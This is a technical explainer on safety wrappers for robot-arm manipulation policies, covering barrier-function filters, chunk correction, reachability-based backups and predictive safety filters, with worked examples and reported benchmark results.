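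A standstill can also injure a hand trapped between the gripper and the table. Motors that hold their position keep pressing, and locked brakes may prevent the person from pushing the arm away. The energy limits in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* cover only the first impact, and the framework relies on a separate reaction to limit the force that follows. In the paper's tests, a force sensor on the tool triggered this reaction within 100 milliseconds. If a hand is trapped, the fallback has to release the pressure, for example by moving the arm back the way it came.

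## Changing the proposed action as little as possible

When the policy proposes an unsafe action, a safety wrapper can replace it with the closest action that meets a safety condition, rather than stopping the arm. An arm that was about to clip the corner of the laptop zone then swings a little wider and continues to the rack.

### The barrier condition and the quadratic programme

The safety condition usually comes from a control barrier function h, which is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a gripper near the laptop, h can simply be the clearance. The condition limits how fast h may fall:

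ḣ ≥ −k·h

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and k is a constant that the engineer chooses. The gripper may approach quickly when it is far from the zone. The limit tightens as the gripper gets closer, and at the boundary h may not fall at all.

The wrapper then looks for the command u that solves

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to ḣ ≥ −k·h

This is a quadratic programme, because the quantity to minimise is quadratic in u and the condition is linear in u. If any command meets the condition, there is exactly one best command, and standard software finds it quickly. If the policy's own command meets the condition, the wrapper leaves it unchanged.

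Suppose the gripper is 0.10 metres from the zone and k is 2 per second. Its approach speed is then limited to 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 metres per second. The wrapper reduces a proposed speed of 0.5 metres per second to 0.2 but leaves 0.15 unchanged. A gripper that always moves at the limit has a clearance of 0.10·e^(−2t) metres after t seconds, which is 3.7 cm after half a second and 1.4 cm after a second, and never reaches zero. A larger k lets the gripper approach faster and slow down later.

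In three dimensions, the wrapper reduces only the part of the motion that leads towards the zone. Suppose the gripper, treated as a point, is at (0.55, 0.00, 0.25), 10 cm to the right of the laptop zone. The policy commands 0.3 metres per second away from the base and 0.5 to the left. The wrapper keeps the 0.3 and cuts the 0.5 to 0.2. With a single condition, this takes one line of arithmetic, where n is the direction away from the zone, with length 1:

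u_safe = u_policy + max(0, −n·u_policy − k·h)·n

The gripper slides along the side of the zone. After half a second it reaches the far edge at x = 0.70, where it can turn left behind the laptop. This detour is unplanned and happens because the policy's command already had a component along the zone.

To protect the whole arm, the wrapper needs one condition for every sphere on the arm and its load. The unknowns are now the joint speeds q̇:

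nᵢ·Jᵢ(q)q̇ ≥ −k(d(cᵢ) − rᵢ) for every sphere i

The matrix Jᵢ converts joint speeds into the velocity of the centre of sphere i. Each sphere adds one condition to the programme, so a model with 59 spheres adds 59.

### Holding a command for a whole control cycle

The proof that h stays positive assumes that the controller updates the command continuously. A real controller computes a command and holds it until the next cycle. If the gripper starts 0.10 metres from the zone and moves toward it at 0.2 metres per second for 0.6 seconds, it travels 0.12 metres and ends up 0.02 metres inside, even though the command met the condition when the wrapper computed it.

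When the wrapper holds a command for time T, the clearance can fall from h to (1 − kT)h. It stays positive if kT is less than 1, which for k = 2 means cycles shorter than half a second. AEGIS, the filter that *VLSA* introduced in December 2025, uses k = 10 and runs 20 cycles a second, so each cycle can use up at most half of the remaining clearance.

This bound also holds in three dimensions if a point moves in a straight line near a convex zone. The condition keeps the point in front of a plane that touches the zone at its nearest point, and a convex zone lies entirely behind that plane. A zone with a dent can extend past the plane, so the engineer must split it into convex pieces and write a condition for each. Suppose one piece is 10 cm ahead of the gripper and another is 11 cm to its right. A condition for the nearest piece alone would allow the gripper to move right at 1.5 metres per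 second, and a tenth of a second later it would be 4 cm inside the other piece.

Instead of limiting the rate of change, the wrapper can limit the value of h at the next sample:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now), with γ between 0 and 1

This is a discrete-time barrier condition, where γ is the largest fraction by which h may decrease in one cycle. With γ = 0.5 and a cycle of 0.6 seconds, a gripper 10 cm from the zone may move at most 5 cm closer in the next cycle, which limits its speed towards the zone to 0.083 metres per second.

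However, testing only the next sample can miss tunnelling. The gripper that jumped from 5 cm in front of the laptop's raised screen to 5 cm behind it has the same h before and after, so it meets the condition for any γ. A quadratic programme avoids this for convex zones by replacing h with a linear approximation, which again keeps the gripper in front of the plane.

The linear approximation also introduces an error when joints turn, because points on the arm then follow arcs rather than straight lines. If a point's acceleration is at most a, then after a cycle of length T the point can be up to a·T²/2 closer to the zone than the approximation predicts. With the 1.8 metres per second squared calculated earlier for the simplified arm, this error is at most 9 mm at ten cycles a second and less than a thousandth of a millimetre at a thousand. The wrapper can allow for the error by requiring that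 much extra predicted clearance at the end of each cycle.

The condition also assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. With k = 10 and a clearance of 20 cm, it allows the gripper to approach at 2 metres per second, but if the gripper brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 cm to stop. One remedy is to define h as the clearance that would be left after braking, d − v²/2a, which limits the speed at 20 cm to 1.4 metres per second. Another is to run the corrected action only if it passes the step-plus-stop check.

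### Filters for vision-language-action models

AEGIS first uses a vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, to identify the one object most likely to be in the way, based on the instruction and a camera image. An object detector finds that object in the image, depth measurements from two viewpoints locate it in space, and the software fits an ellipsoid around it. The quadratic programme has a single condition, which keeps the gripper's ellipsoid apart from the obstacle's, so AEGIS does not protect the rest of the arm. Solving the programme takes 0.36 milliseconds per step.

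*VLSA* tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated runs on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark built for this purpose. When the gripper could move but not rotate, the policy π0.5 avoided collisions in 18.7 percent of runs on its own and in 77.9 percent with AEGIS. Another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, avoided them in 15.1 percent without a filter. Task success with π0.5 rose from 50.9 to 68.1 percent, partly because the unfiltered policy often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the object it was meant to pick up. With rotation allowed, AEGIS raised collision avoidance from 17.1 to 68.9 percent and task success from 57.8 to 67.5 percent. A run with a collision could still count as a success, so these figures don't show how often the robot completed the task without a collision.

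The researchers prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the two ellipsoids contain the real objects. But before fitting the obstacle's ellipsoid, the software discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the centre. This removes stray measurements, but it could also remove points on the neck of a bottle. The researchers attribute the remaining collisions to this kind of trimming, to obstacles that the software misidentified or misplaced, and to unprotected parts of the arm.

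#### Obstacles that move

A large vision-language model is too slow to run in every control cycle. According to *Your Model Already Knows*, filters that depend on one therefore identify obstacles only at the start of a run, and this information goes out of date when something moves. The paper's own filter, KNOWS (June 2026), identifies obstacles partly by using the policy, π0.5. The policy has many attention heads, components that weigh the parts of the camera image differently, and one of them reliably gives the most weight to the object the arm is about to approach. KNOWS exempts this object and treats everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly receives the most weight, it exempts nothing.

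A separate network tracks the objects 20 times a second. KNOWS moves each ellipsoid with its object but never refits the ellipsoid's shape, so a bottle that falls over keeps an upright ellipsoid. Like AEGIS, KNOWS protects only the gripper.

The researchers compared KNOWS with the unfiltered policy and with a filter that received one obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start and never updated it. The table shows their results averaged over the four groups of tasks in SafeLIBERO. In runs with a moving obstacle, it moved for 1.5 seconds and then stopped.

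| Filter | Collisions, stationary obstacle | Success without collision, stationary | Collisions, moving obstacle | Success without collision, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
| Fixed obstacle position | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

With a moving obstacle, the fixed filter was hardly better than no filter, while KNOWS did as well as it had with a stationary one, though more than a quarter of its runs still ended in a collision. The paper describes its barrier function as a practical margin and doesn't claim that it certifies safety. The filter takes 49.3 milliseconds per cycle on average and has a limit of 50, so cycles only slightly slower than average miss the deadline.

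If the quadratic programme has no solution, KNOWS commands zero motion. But unlike the step-plus-stop check, the filter does not verify in advance that the arm has room to brake.

#### Correcting a whole chunk

Correcting each action separately can make the arm jerk, because the filter ignores how one correction fits with the next. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, therefore correct all the actions in a chunk together:

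minimise Σ‖uₖ − uₖ,policy‖² + λ·Σ‖uₖ − uₖ₋₁‖² + ρ·Σξₖ

subject to hₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − γ)hₖ − ξₖ and ξₖ ≥ 0

The term with λ keeps neighbouring actions similar. The slack ξₖ lets the chunk break the barrier condition, with a penalty weighted by ρ. The programme can therefore return an answer even when no chunk meets the condition, but the condition is no longer a hard limit.

Suppose the gripper may approach at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the policy proposes 0.5, each action lasts T = 0.1 seconds, and ρ is 4. For a single action, the optimal solution reduces the speed by at most ρT/2 = 0.2, so the filter sends 0.3 metres per second, which exceeds the limit. A large enough ρ prevents such violations whenever a solution without slack exists.

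The evidence for this filter is a single demonstration on a real robot. The policy π0 had to put a bowl on a plate with a fragile bottle in the way. It knocked the bottle over without the filter and went around it with the filter on. Cui and colleagues report no success or collision rates for the filter. They define h from the distance between "the robot" and the obstacles, but don't say whether that includes the whole arm.

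#### Protecting the whole arm

Wilkinson and colleagues enforce their barrier condition on the whole arm and anything it holds. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) describes another recent filter that covers more than one link.

An earlier system also accounts for contact between the arm's own links and for limits on joint angles and speeds. *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) combines a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a quadratic programme called iKinQP. The policy proposes a change in joint angles. The software turns this change into a path of 11 points, 0.05 seconds apart, and corrects each point so that the arm stays at least 1.5 cm from every obstacle. The robot runs the first seven points before the policy proposes its next action.

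They trained the policy in simulation to carry a peg across a table, then added a block that it had never encountered:

| Position of the block | Collisions without correction | Collisions with correction | Task success with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the path | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| Partly in the way | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Far from the path | 32% | 0% | 100% |

Each figure comes from a simple reaching task with a stationary block, and the software had the block's exact position. A hundred runs also can't rule out rare collisions.

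The number of points the robot ran before consulting the policy again had a large effect on success and collisions. In short tests of 20 runs with the block across the path, the arm never reached the goal when it ran only four points at a time. With six to eight points, it succeeded in at least 90 percent of runs and had no collisions. With nine points it collided in 20 percent of runs, and with all 11 in 15 percent. The smallest clearance shrank from 1.83 cm with six points to 1.52 cm with eight. Spalter and colleagues mention that each step can leave a small error between the intended and actual positions, which may be why longer sequences are riskier.

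### Steering the policy while it forms a chunk

All these filters run after the policy has finished generating its action. When a policy builds a chunk from random noise, the wrapper can also correct the unfinished chunk and let the policy continue from there. In flow matching, the method that π0.5 uses, a network repeatedly calculates how to change the whole chunk so that it looks more like a demonstrated motion.

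English and colleagues (July 2026) apply a barrier condition at each of the ten steps in which π0.5 forms a chunk:

1. The network changes all ten actions in the chunk.
2. The software adds up the actions to predict ten future gripper positions.
3. It tests the discrete-time condition between neighbouring positions, with γ = 0.9 and a margin of 1 cm.
4. If the condition fails anywhere, the software finds the smallest change to the chunk that restores it, and the network continues from the corrected version.

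The software can therefore avoid a collision eight actions ahead by slightly changing the first few actions, and the network can adapt the rest of the chunk.

On SafeLIBERO, this method avoided collisions in 82.8 percent of runs and completed the task in 81.6 percent, compared with 77.9 and 68.1 percent for AEGIS. The difference was largest in the long tasks, where this method succeeded in 76.8 percent of runs and AEGIS in 43.8 percent. But English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while the AEGIS figures match those in *VLSA*, where AEGIS had to find the obstacles with cameras. The comparison therefore overstates the benefit of correcting during generation. Another limitation is that their method protects only the gripper.

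#### Why guidance gives no hard guarantee

A simpler way to steer generation is to add a collision penalty and push the chunk in the direction that lowers it. Researchers call this guidance. The result is then a compromise between the penalty and the network. Suppose the network pulls the last waypoint towards y = 0.12, which is 2 cm inside the laptop zone, and the penalty pulls it back towards the boundary at 0.10 with a weight w. The two balance at

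y = (0.12 + 0.10·w)/(1 + w)

With w = 9, the waypoint ends 2 mm inside the zone. A larger weight brings it closer to the boundary but never out of the zone.

English and colleagues avoid this problem by solving for the condition itself and making the last correction after the network's last step, but their finished chunk can still be unsafe. The corrected problem isn't convex, so the solver may miss a solution that exists. The software also tests only the predicted positions, not the motion between them, and assumes that the gripper moves exactly as commanded.

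Their distance formula also usually overestimates the clearance between the gripper and an obstacle. It models the gripper as an ellipsoid and measures from the point where a line from its centre to the obstacle's centre leaves the surface, which usually isn't the nearest point. With their gripper dimensions and an obstacle centred 10 cm away in both x and y, the formula overestimates the clearance by 7 mm, most of the 1 cm margin. In one group of SafeLIBERO runs, the method avoided collisions 46 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for AEGIS. English and colleagues suggest that the ellipsoid model underestimated the clearance needed in those runs.

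Guidance is still useful if a separate continuous check decides whether the robot runs the finished chunk.

### When no small correction works

#### Two zones with no room between them

As long as the robot starts outside every zone and the zones don't move, standing still meets the barrier condition. If a zone moves or grows, the programme may have no solution. Suppose the gripper is 10 cm wide and sits in the middle of a 12 cm gap, with 1 cm of clearance on each side. A new camera measurement then moves both zones 2 cm inwards, so h is −1 cm on both sides. With k = 2, one condition requires the gripper to move left at 2 cm per second or faster, and the other requires it to move right at least that fast, so no command can meet both.

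A single moving obstacle can have the same effect. If a hand 10 cm away approaches at 1 metre per second, the gripper must retreat at 0.8 metres per second or more to meet the condition. An arm that can retreat at only 0.5 metres per second has no permitted command.

A wrapper needs a separate response for such cases. KNOWS stops the robot, while Cui and colleagues use slack that permits a constraint violation. In Spalter and colleagues' system, if the arm comes within 1.5 cm of an obstacle, the software steers it towards either a saved position farther from the obstacle or one of three preset poses high above the table.

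#### Joints that can't follow the correction

A filter that corrects the gripper's velocity relies on another program to convert that velocity into joint speeds. Suppose the simplified arm has its upper arm vertical and its forearm pointing 30 degrees below horizontal, which puts the gripper 2.5 cm above the laptop zone. To move the gripper straight outwards at 0.5 metres per second, the shoulder has to turn forwards at 1.25 radians per second while the elbow opens at the same rate.

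If the elbow can turn at only 1 radian per second and the software slows only that joint to its limit, the gripper sinks towards the laptop at 12 cm per second, but the barrier condition with k = 2 allows only 5. Slowing both joints by the same factor avoids this because the gripper moves in the same direction, only more slowly. But if the elbow is already fully open, that factor is zero and the arm stops.

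Spalter and colleagues include the joint limits in the quadratic programme, which restricts it to motions the joints can perform. The filters that correct only the gripper's motion can't impose these limits directly. *Your Model Already Knows* acknowledges that its safety condition holds on the real arm only to the extent that the arm's own controller follows the corrected commands.

#### Situations the policy hasn't learned

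A correction can keep the arm out of the zone and still make the task fail. *VLSA* reports that AEGIS sometimes raised the gripper to heights that were rare in the policy's training data, where the policy behaved erratically and didn't recover. In the long tasks with rotation allowed, AEGIS raised collision avoidance from 16.5 to 59.8 percent, but task success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent. KNOWS also lowered success in long tasks with a stationary obstacle, from 58.5 to 49.0 percent at one difficulty level and from 47.0 to 35.0 percent at the other. Similarly, in Römer and colleagues' comparison, the arm sorted blocks successfully far more often with path-consistent braking than with a barrier filter.

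Letting the policy adapt to each correction may reduce the damage, as English and colleagues argue from their results on long tasks. Camera errors probably don't explain their whole advantage over AEGIS. The fixed filter in *Your Model Already Knows* also received exact obstacle positions, yet it completed only about 54 percent of the long tasks, compared with 76.8 percent for English and colleagues' method. The two set-ups differ in other ways, though, so a fair test would run both kinds of correction on the same policy with the same obstacle data.

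#### Stuck in a pocket

Suppose a lamp stands beside the far end of the laptop, and its zone runs from 0.70 to 0.80 in x and from −0.15 to 0.10 in y. The two zones form an inside corner. The gripper that slid along the laptop zone in the earlier example now slides into this corner, and its clearance from each zone shrinks towards zero. To get around the lamp, it would first have to move back about 25 cm to the right, but the policy keeps commanding it to move left.

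The filter can't make the gripper back out of the corner. Standing still is permitted, and it is closer to the policy's command than any command that points against it. The filter picks the closest permitted command, so it never reverses the policy's motion, however long the gripper stays in the corner. For the same reason, a gripper that heads straight at a flat zone, with no sideways motion, creeps up to it and stays there.

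Correcting a whole chunk helps with obstacles the arm can pass within that chunk. In SafeLIBERO, ten actions last half a second, and at 0.5 metres per second the gripper would need all of that time just to back out of the corner. If the policy commands the same velocity throughout the chunk, the smallest correction still doesn't move the gripper backwards, because stopping for the whole chunk would be a smaller change.

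## Planning a detour or handing over to a backup controller

To get out of the corner between the laptop and the lamp, the gripper has to move about 25 cm in a direction the policy never commands. Stopping or applying the smallest correction leaves it in the corner. Other fallbacks replace the policy's proposal with a new stretch of motion from an optimiser, a second trained controller, another attempt by the policy or a conventional motion planner.

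### RAIL: the policy's next steps plus a planned stop

*RAIL* (Reachability-Aided Imitation Learning; Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) applies the step-plus-stop check to imitation policies that output long chunks of actions. The robot may run the start of a chunk only if a verified stopping motion begins where that part ends. RAIL searches a small family of motions for one that stops without touching anything, whereas Thumm and Althoff use a fixed braking motion.

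The search can find a safe path when braking alone fails. Suppose the gripper, treated as a point, is at x = 0.42, 8 cm short of the laptop zone, and moving left at 1 metre per second. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 10 cm, so a straight stop ends inside the zone. If the gripper can also accelerate towards the base at the same rate while it brakes, it moves 3 cm in that direction before it reaches the zone. At x = 0.39, it passes in front of the laptop and can stop there.

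Each motion in the family depends on only a few numbers k, one per joint for an arm. The planner solves

minimise f(x₀, k), subject to g(x₀, k) < 0

where x₀ is the robot's state at the start of the backup motion. The condition on g keeps the robot's swept volume clear of obstacles, and f can measure how far the motion departs from the policy's plan. For arms, RAIL adapts ARMTD, a planner that Holmes, Kousik and colleagues published in 2020. Seven joints give seven unknowns, compared with 224 if the optimiser had to choose 32 separate actions for every joint.

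The reachability-based trajectory safeguard (Shao et al., 2021), a wrapper for reinforcement learning, restricts the robot to motions from such a family. RAIL keeps the policy's own actions whenever they pass the safety check, because the family is too simple to reproduce the detail of human demonstrations.

While the robot runs one part of its motion, the software prepares the next:

```
head, backup = split(plan_stop(current_state))

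until the task is done:
    start running head
    end       = predicted state when head finishes
    chunk     = policy(predicted observation at end)
    next_head = first part of chunk
    new_stop  = plan_stop(end of next_head)
    if next_head is clear and new_stop exists:
        head, backup = next_head, new_stop
    else:
        head, backup = split(backup)
    if backup is empty:                 # the robot has stopped
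        head, backup = split(plan_stop(end))
```

The induction proof for the step-plus-stop check also covers this loop, because the robot keeps each verified stop until it has verified a new one.

#### Enclosing the policy's steps

The policy's own steps also need a continuous check. RAIL divides them into short time slices and bounds each joint's angle within a slice, using the joint's position, speed and maximum acceleration. It then encloses every link by calculating with sets of rotation matrices, much as interval arithmetic calculates with ranges of numbers. To bound the sine and cosine, it uses a rectangle turned to follow the arc they trace, which fits more tightly than a box with sides along the axes. One side of the rectangle is the chord between the ends of the arc, and the other is the arc's height above that chord.

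When the base of the simplified arm turns from 15 to 18 degrees, this rectangle is 43 mm long and 0.3 mm wide at the gripper. All of it lies within 0.3 mm of the gripper's circle, compared with 12 mm for the corners of the interval box. An implementation should centre the rectangle halfway between the chord and the top of the arc, as the paper's proof requires. The formula printed in the first version centres it on the chord, which leaves out the top of the arc.

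A bigger weakness is the acceleration limit, which the researchers take from the demonstrations and raise slightly. Nothing keeps the policy within this limit in an unfamiliar scene. With slices of 0.05 seconds and an assumed limit of 10 radians per second squared, a base joint that accelerates twice as hard can turn 0.7 degrees further than the check allows for, which is 12 mm at the end of the outstretched arm. The low-level controller would have to enforce the limit for the check to be sound.

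#### Results

In the maze tests, a simulated point-like robot had to reach a goal without touching the walls or exceeding a speed limit. The researchers deliberately trained its policy on recordings that included collisions. In the pick-and-place test, a simulated arm had to take a can out of clutter and put it in a bin. The researchers tested a diffusion policy and ACT, which generates action chunks with a transformer, on this task.

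| Task and method | Success | Success without a violation | Average length (time steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 278 |
| Medium maze, backup planner alone | 58% | 58% | 692 |
| Medium maze, RAIL | 97% | 97% | 310 |
| Large maze, diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 470 |
| Large maze, backup planner alone | 49% | 49% | 921 |
| Large maze, RAIL | 95% | 95% | 532 |
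| Pick-and-place, diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 723 |
| Pick-and-place, diffusion policy with RAIL | 68% | 68% | 1,385 |
| Pick-and-place, ACT | 74% | 62% | 1,435 |
| Pick-and-place, ACT with RAIL | 58% | 58% | 1,294 |

RAIL had no collisions in any of these tests. In the mazes, the combination works because the policy always found the goal, though it usually broke a rule on the way, and the backup planner kept the rules, though it often got stuck because it doesn't plan far enough ahead. Guiding the policy with a network that predicts safety raised its rate of reaching the goal without breaking a rule only from 15 to 18 percent. Because of the training data, the 15 percent is a poor guide to how ordinary policies perform.

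On the arm, violation-free success rose by 10 points for the diffusion policy and fell by 4 for ACT. Each figure is an average over five trained versions of the policy, with 50 runs each, so the rise is only a little larger than chance could produce, and chance could easily explain the fall.

RAIL helped more when the robot ran fewer actions between checks. Across eight versions of the diffusion policy, it raised violation-free success by an average of 9 points when the robot ran 8 actions at a time, and by 2 points when it ran 16. For ACT, RAIL raised success by an average of 2 points with 8 actions and lowered it by 7 with 16. This is probably because a longer sequence is more likely to contain a collision, and rejecting it also discards the good actions before the collision.

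RAIL nearly doubled the length of the diffusion policy's runs. In one run through a narrow gap, the policy repeatedly generated unsafe plans before one passed the safety check, and the same thing happened on the way out.

The RAIL paper also describes a test on a real Franka arm among wine glasses and stacked blocks, where each plan took 0.42 seconds. It reports that the arm completed the task safely but gives no success rate. The mug arm could use a planner that takes 0.42 seconds, because its chunks last 0.8 seconds and the software plans each one during the previous chunk. But RAIL assumes that obstacles don't move, and a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 84 cm in 0.42 seconds.

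RAIL also has to predict what the policy will observe at the end of the current part, because it queries the policy for the next chunk before the robot gets there. This is easy when the observation consists of joint angles and object positions but much harder when it includes camera images, so RAIL doesn't transfer easily to vision-language-action models. The check on the policy's steps doesn't account for tracking error, so an engineer has to add a margin for it.

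#### Generating the chunk and its backup together

RAIL has no influence on which chunk the policy generates. If the policy prefers to pass an obstacle on one side and the backup planner can only escape to the other, RAIL rejects one chunk after another. Jung, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints*, therefore generate the chunk x and the backup parameters k together. Their method, JM2D, aims to draw pairs with probability

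p(x, k) ∝ p(x)·p(k)·V(x, k)

Here p(x) is the policy's distribution over chunks, p(k) is a starting distribution over backups, and V scores how well a chunk and a backup fit together, with a score of zero if the backup breaks a constraint. The policy turns noise into a chunk over several steps. At each step, the software completes several candidate chunks, pairs them with several candidate backups and scores every pair. It then steers the unfinished chunk towards the pairs that scored well.

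JM2D and RAIL were both tested in a maze whose walls were thickened after training. With a good backup planner, RAIL succeeded safely in 90 percent of 50 runs and JM2D in 94 percent, which is no real difference. But JM2D needed the external filter in only 24 percent of time steps, compared with 52 percent for RAIL. When the backup planner could accelerate in only two of the four directions, RAIL's rate of safe success fell to 62 or 60 percent, depending on which two were available, and JM2D's fell to 76 or 88 percent.

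JM2D needs more computation, and it helps less if the policy's samples are all alike. Steering also can't guarantee that the finished pair is safe, so the robot still needs a final check and a separate backup planner.

### The predictive safety filter

RAIL accepts or rejects the policy's steps but never adjusts them. The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, looks for the command closest to the policy's from which the robot can still reach a safe state. In each cycle, it solves

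minimise ‖u₀ − u_policy‖ over u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}

subject to, for every step i:

- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), the model of how the robot moves
- xᵢ and uᵢ within the limits on states and commands
- x_N in a safe end set, where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely

The robot runs only the first command, u₀, and the filter solves the problem again in the next cycle. The objective contains only u₀, so the optimiser can choose the later commands for safety alone.

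Suppose the gripper is 18 cm from the laptop zone and moving towards it at 1 metre per second, and the policy's command would keep it at that speed. The filter plans three steps of 0.1 seconds, the gripper can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, and the safe end set is a standstill outside the zone. The permitted first command closest to the policy's is to brake at 1 metre per second squared. The planned speeds are then 1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0 metres per second, and the gripper travels 9.5, 6.5 and 2 cm, exactly 18 cm in total. The step-plus-stop check would have rejected the policy's step and immediately braked at full strength.

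#### Using the last solution when the solver fails

After one step, the gripper is 8.5 cm from the zone and moving at 0.9 metres per second. If the solver now finds no new plan, the gripper can still follow the rest of the previous one, braking at 5 and then 4 metres per second squared to stop in front of the zone.

The previous plan contained N commands that led to the safe end set, and the robot has run the first one. If the model is right, the robot is now where that plan predicted, so the other N − 1 commands still lead to the set. After j failures in a row, N − j commands are left. When none are left, the robot is in the safe end set and the known controller takes over. For the mug arm, that controller holds the joints still.

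The full problem can fail even with a perfect solver, because a robot that can reach the safe end set in N − 1 steps may have no route that takes N steps. When this happens, Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter solves the problem again over the shorter horizon. The rest of the old plan already solves this shorter problem, but the solver may find a solution closer to the policy's command.

If the model is slightly wrong, the robot won't be exactly where the plan predicted. To leave room for corrections, the filter tightens the limits more for later steps:

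εᵢ = ε·(1 − √ρⁱ)/(1 − √ρ)

Step i may use only the fraction 1 − εᵢ of each limit. The parameter ρ describes how quickly feedback can remove a deviation, and ε sets the size of the allowance. With the paper's values of ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the last of 20 steps may use about 62 percent of each limit.

In the paper's demonstration, a simulated pendulum had to learn to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. With the filter, it succeeded after eight attempts and never violated the limits, while the same learning method without the filter did. The proof guarantees safety with a chosen probability if the model error stays small enough, but it doesn't specify how small. The paper suggests finding a suitable value by simulating many random cases.

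In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that penalises exceeding its limits instead of forbidding it, so it always has a solution. This solution steers the robot back to states where the original problem can be solved. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) covers such filters for robot models that are neural networks.

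In *Safe Imitation Learning of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Flexible Robots*, Mamedov, Reiter and colleagues tested a predictive filter on a simulated arm with two bendable links next to a wall. Their imitation policy and filter together ran about eight times faster than the full predictive controller that the policy imitated. The filter reduced violations considerably, but it didn't remove all of them for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The filter used a coarser model than the simulation, and it penalized violations of the position limits rather than strictly forbidding them.

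An engineer using such a filter for the mug arm has to add a continuous check, because the filter's optimization problem constrains the robot only at the N sampled states, and the planned motion can cross a forbidden zone between them. Avoiding a box also makes the problem non-convex, so the solver can fail to find a solution even when one exists. Like a barrier filter, this filter leaves the gripper stuck in the corner, because it only requires the plan to end in a safe state, not to reach the rack.

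### A trained backup policy

Planning and braking become less useful when standing still is dangerous, such as when something is flying towards the robot. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) trains a second neural network only to avoid collisions. The network receives the positions, speeds and accelerations of the joints and the state of the moving obstacles, and its reward is higher when the robot keeps its distance from them.

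The wrapper uses this backup policy to judge whether the state after the proposed action is recoverable. Every 0.1 seconds, a physics simulator runs the proposed action, then N steps of the backup policy controlling the arm. If nothing collides, the real robot runs the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over for that step. Its action continues a motion the wrapper has already simulated, as a stored stop does.

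To test this, the researchers let the main policy output random actions and measured the average time until a collision:

| Simulated surroundings | No wrapper | Braking as backup | Trained backup, simulated 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects on fixed orbits | 2.6 s | 13.9 s | over 2,000 s |
| Balls thrown from random directions | 3.3 s | 21.3 s | 160 s |
| Person reaching for random points | 3.4 s | 31.9 s | 72 s |

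Braking did badly partly because the researchers also counted contact with a stationary robot as a collision, although Thumm and Althoff accept such contact as safe. All the collisions under braking involved moving obstacles.

The trained backup can fail in three ways. The robot may start in a state the backup policy can't recover from, a collision may occur just after the simulated period ends, or the obstacles may move differently than simulated. The last matters most near people. When the simulation used the person's actual next target, the average time until a collision rose from 72 to over 2,000 seconds.

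Simulating two seconds ahead took 2.3 to 5.2 times as long as the motion, too slow for a real robot. The researchers therefore trained another network on the outcomes of earlier simulations to estimate the probability of a collision. With this risk network, all the computation took 9 to 19 percent of the motion's duration. The wrapper calls the backup policy when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. For a trained reaching policy near the simulated person, a stricter threshold raised the average time between collisions from 96 to 191 seconds but reduced the number of targets reached per second from 0.79 to 0.49.

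In a simplified scene with the orbiting objects, trained policies collided less often with the risk network (once every 4,325 seconds) than with an older method that corrects actions by quadratic programming (once every 2,217 seconds). They also reached more targets with the risk network.

These results give only statistical assurance. A simulation without a collision checks one possible future, whereas a stop verified against reachable occupancy covers every movement the person could make within the assumed speed limit. The simulation also ends after two seconds, when the arm may still be moving, so it can't rule out a later collision. One collision every 72 seconds is 50 an hour, while collaborative robots commonly have to stay below one dangerous failure per million hours. Ordinary use should be safer than this test, in which the simulated person ignored the robot and the main policy acted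 at random, but not 50 million times safer, as that limit would require.

A learned safety score has the same limitation. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, train a function Q(x, u) that scores action u in state x by the safety rewards expected to follow. The filter runs the policy's action if it scores above a threshold, and otherwise runs the highest-scoring action. They prove that a threshold of zero keeps the robot safe if Q is exact, but acknowledge that the filter loses this guarantee when Q is learned, because a learned Q is only approximate. Raising the threshold makes the filter more cautious, but they had to find a good value by trial. When Nakamura and colleagues tested their own learned filter, even the policy with a good grip spilled one sweet.

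As with learned collision checkers, the mug arm can still use a learned backup policy if the evasive movement and the stop after it must pass a geometric check before the arm carries them out.

### Asking the policy again

Because a diffusion policy starts from random noise, the wrapper can reject a chunk, ask for another and run the first one that passes. This requires no new planner, and the resulting motion still resembles the demonstrations.

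*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a learned checker. The checker receives the instruction, the camera image, the robot's state and a chunk of five actions. It returns a confidence that the chunk is valid and a score for how much the chunk should help the task. If the confidence is below 0.275, the policy generates another chunk, up to five attempts.

The average success rate rose from 30.8 to 37.6 percent on four groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with 10,000 runs in each group. Picking one of several chunks at random left the success rate close to its original level, so the gain came from the checker, not the extra samples. Success rose from 86.5 to 90.7 percent on six tasks where the policy already did well.

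The policy needed between 1.3 and 2.0 attempts on average, depending on the task group. Each check took 184 milliseconds, and the average time per decision rose from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds. At that speed, the mug arm would have to stand still between its 0.8-second chunks.

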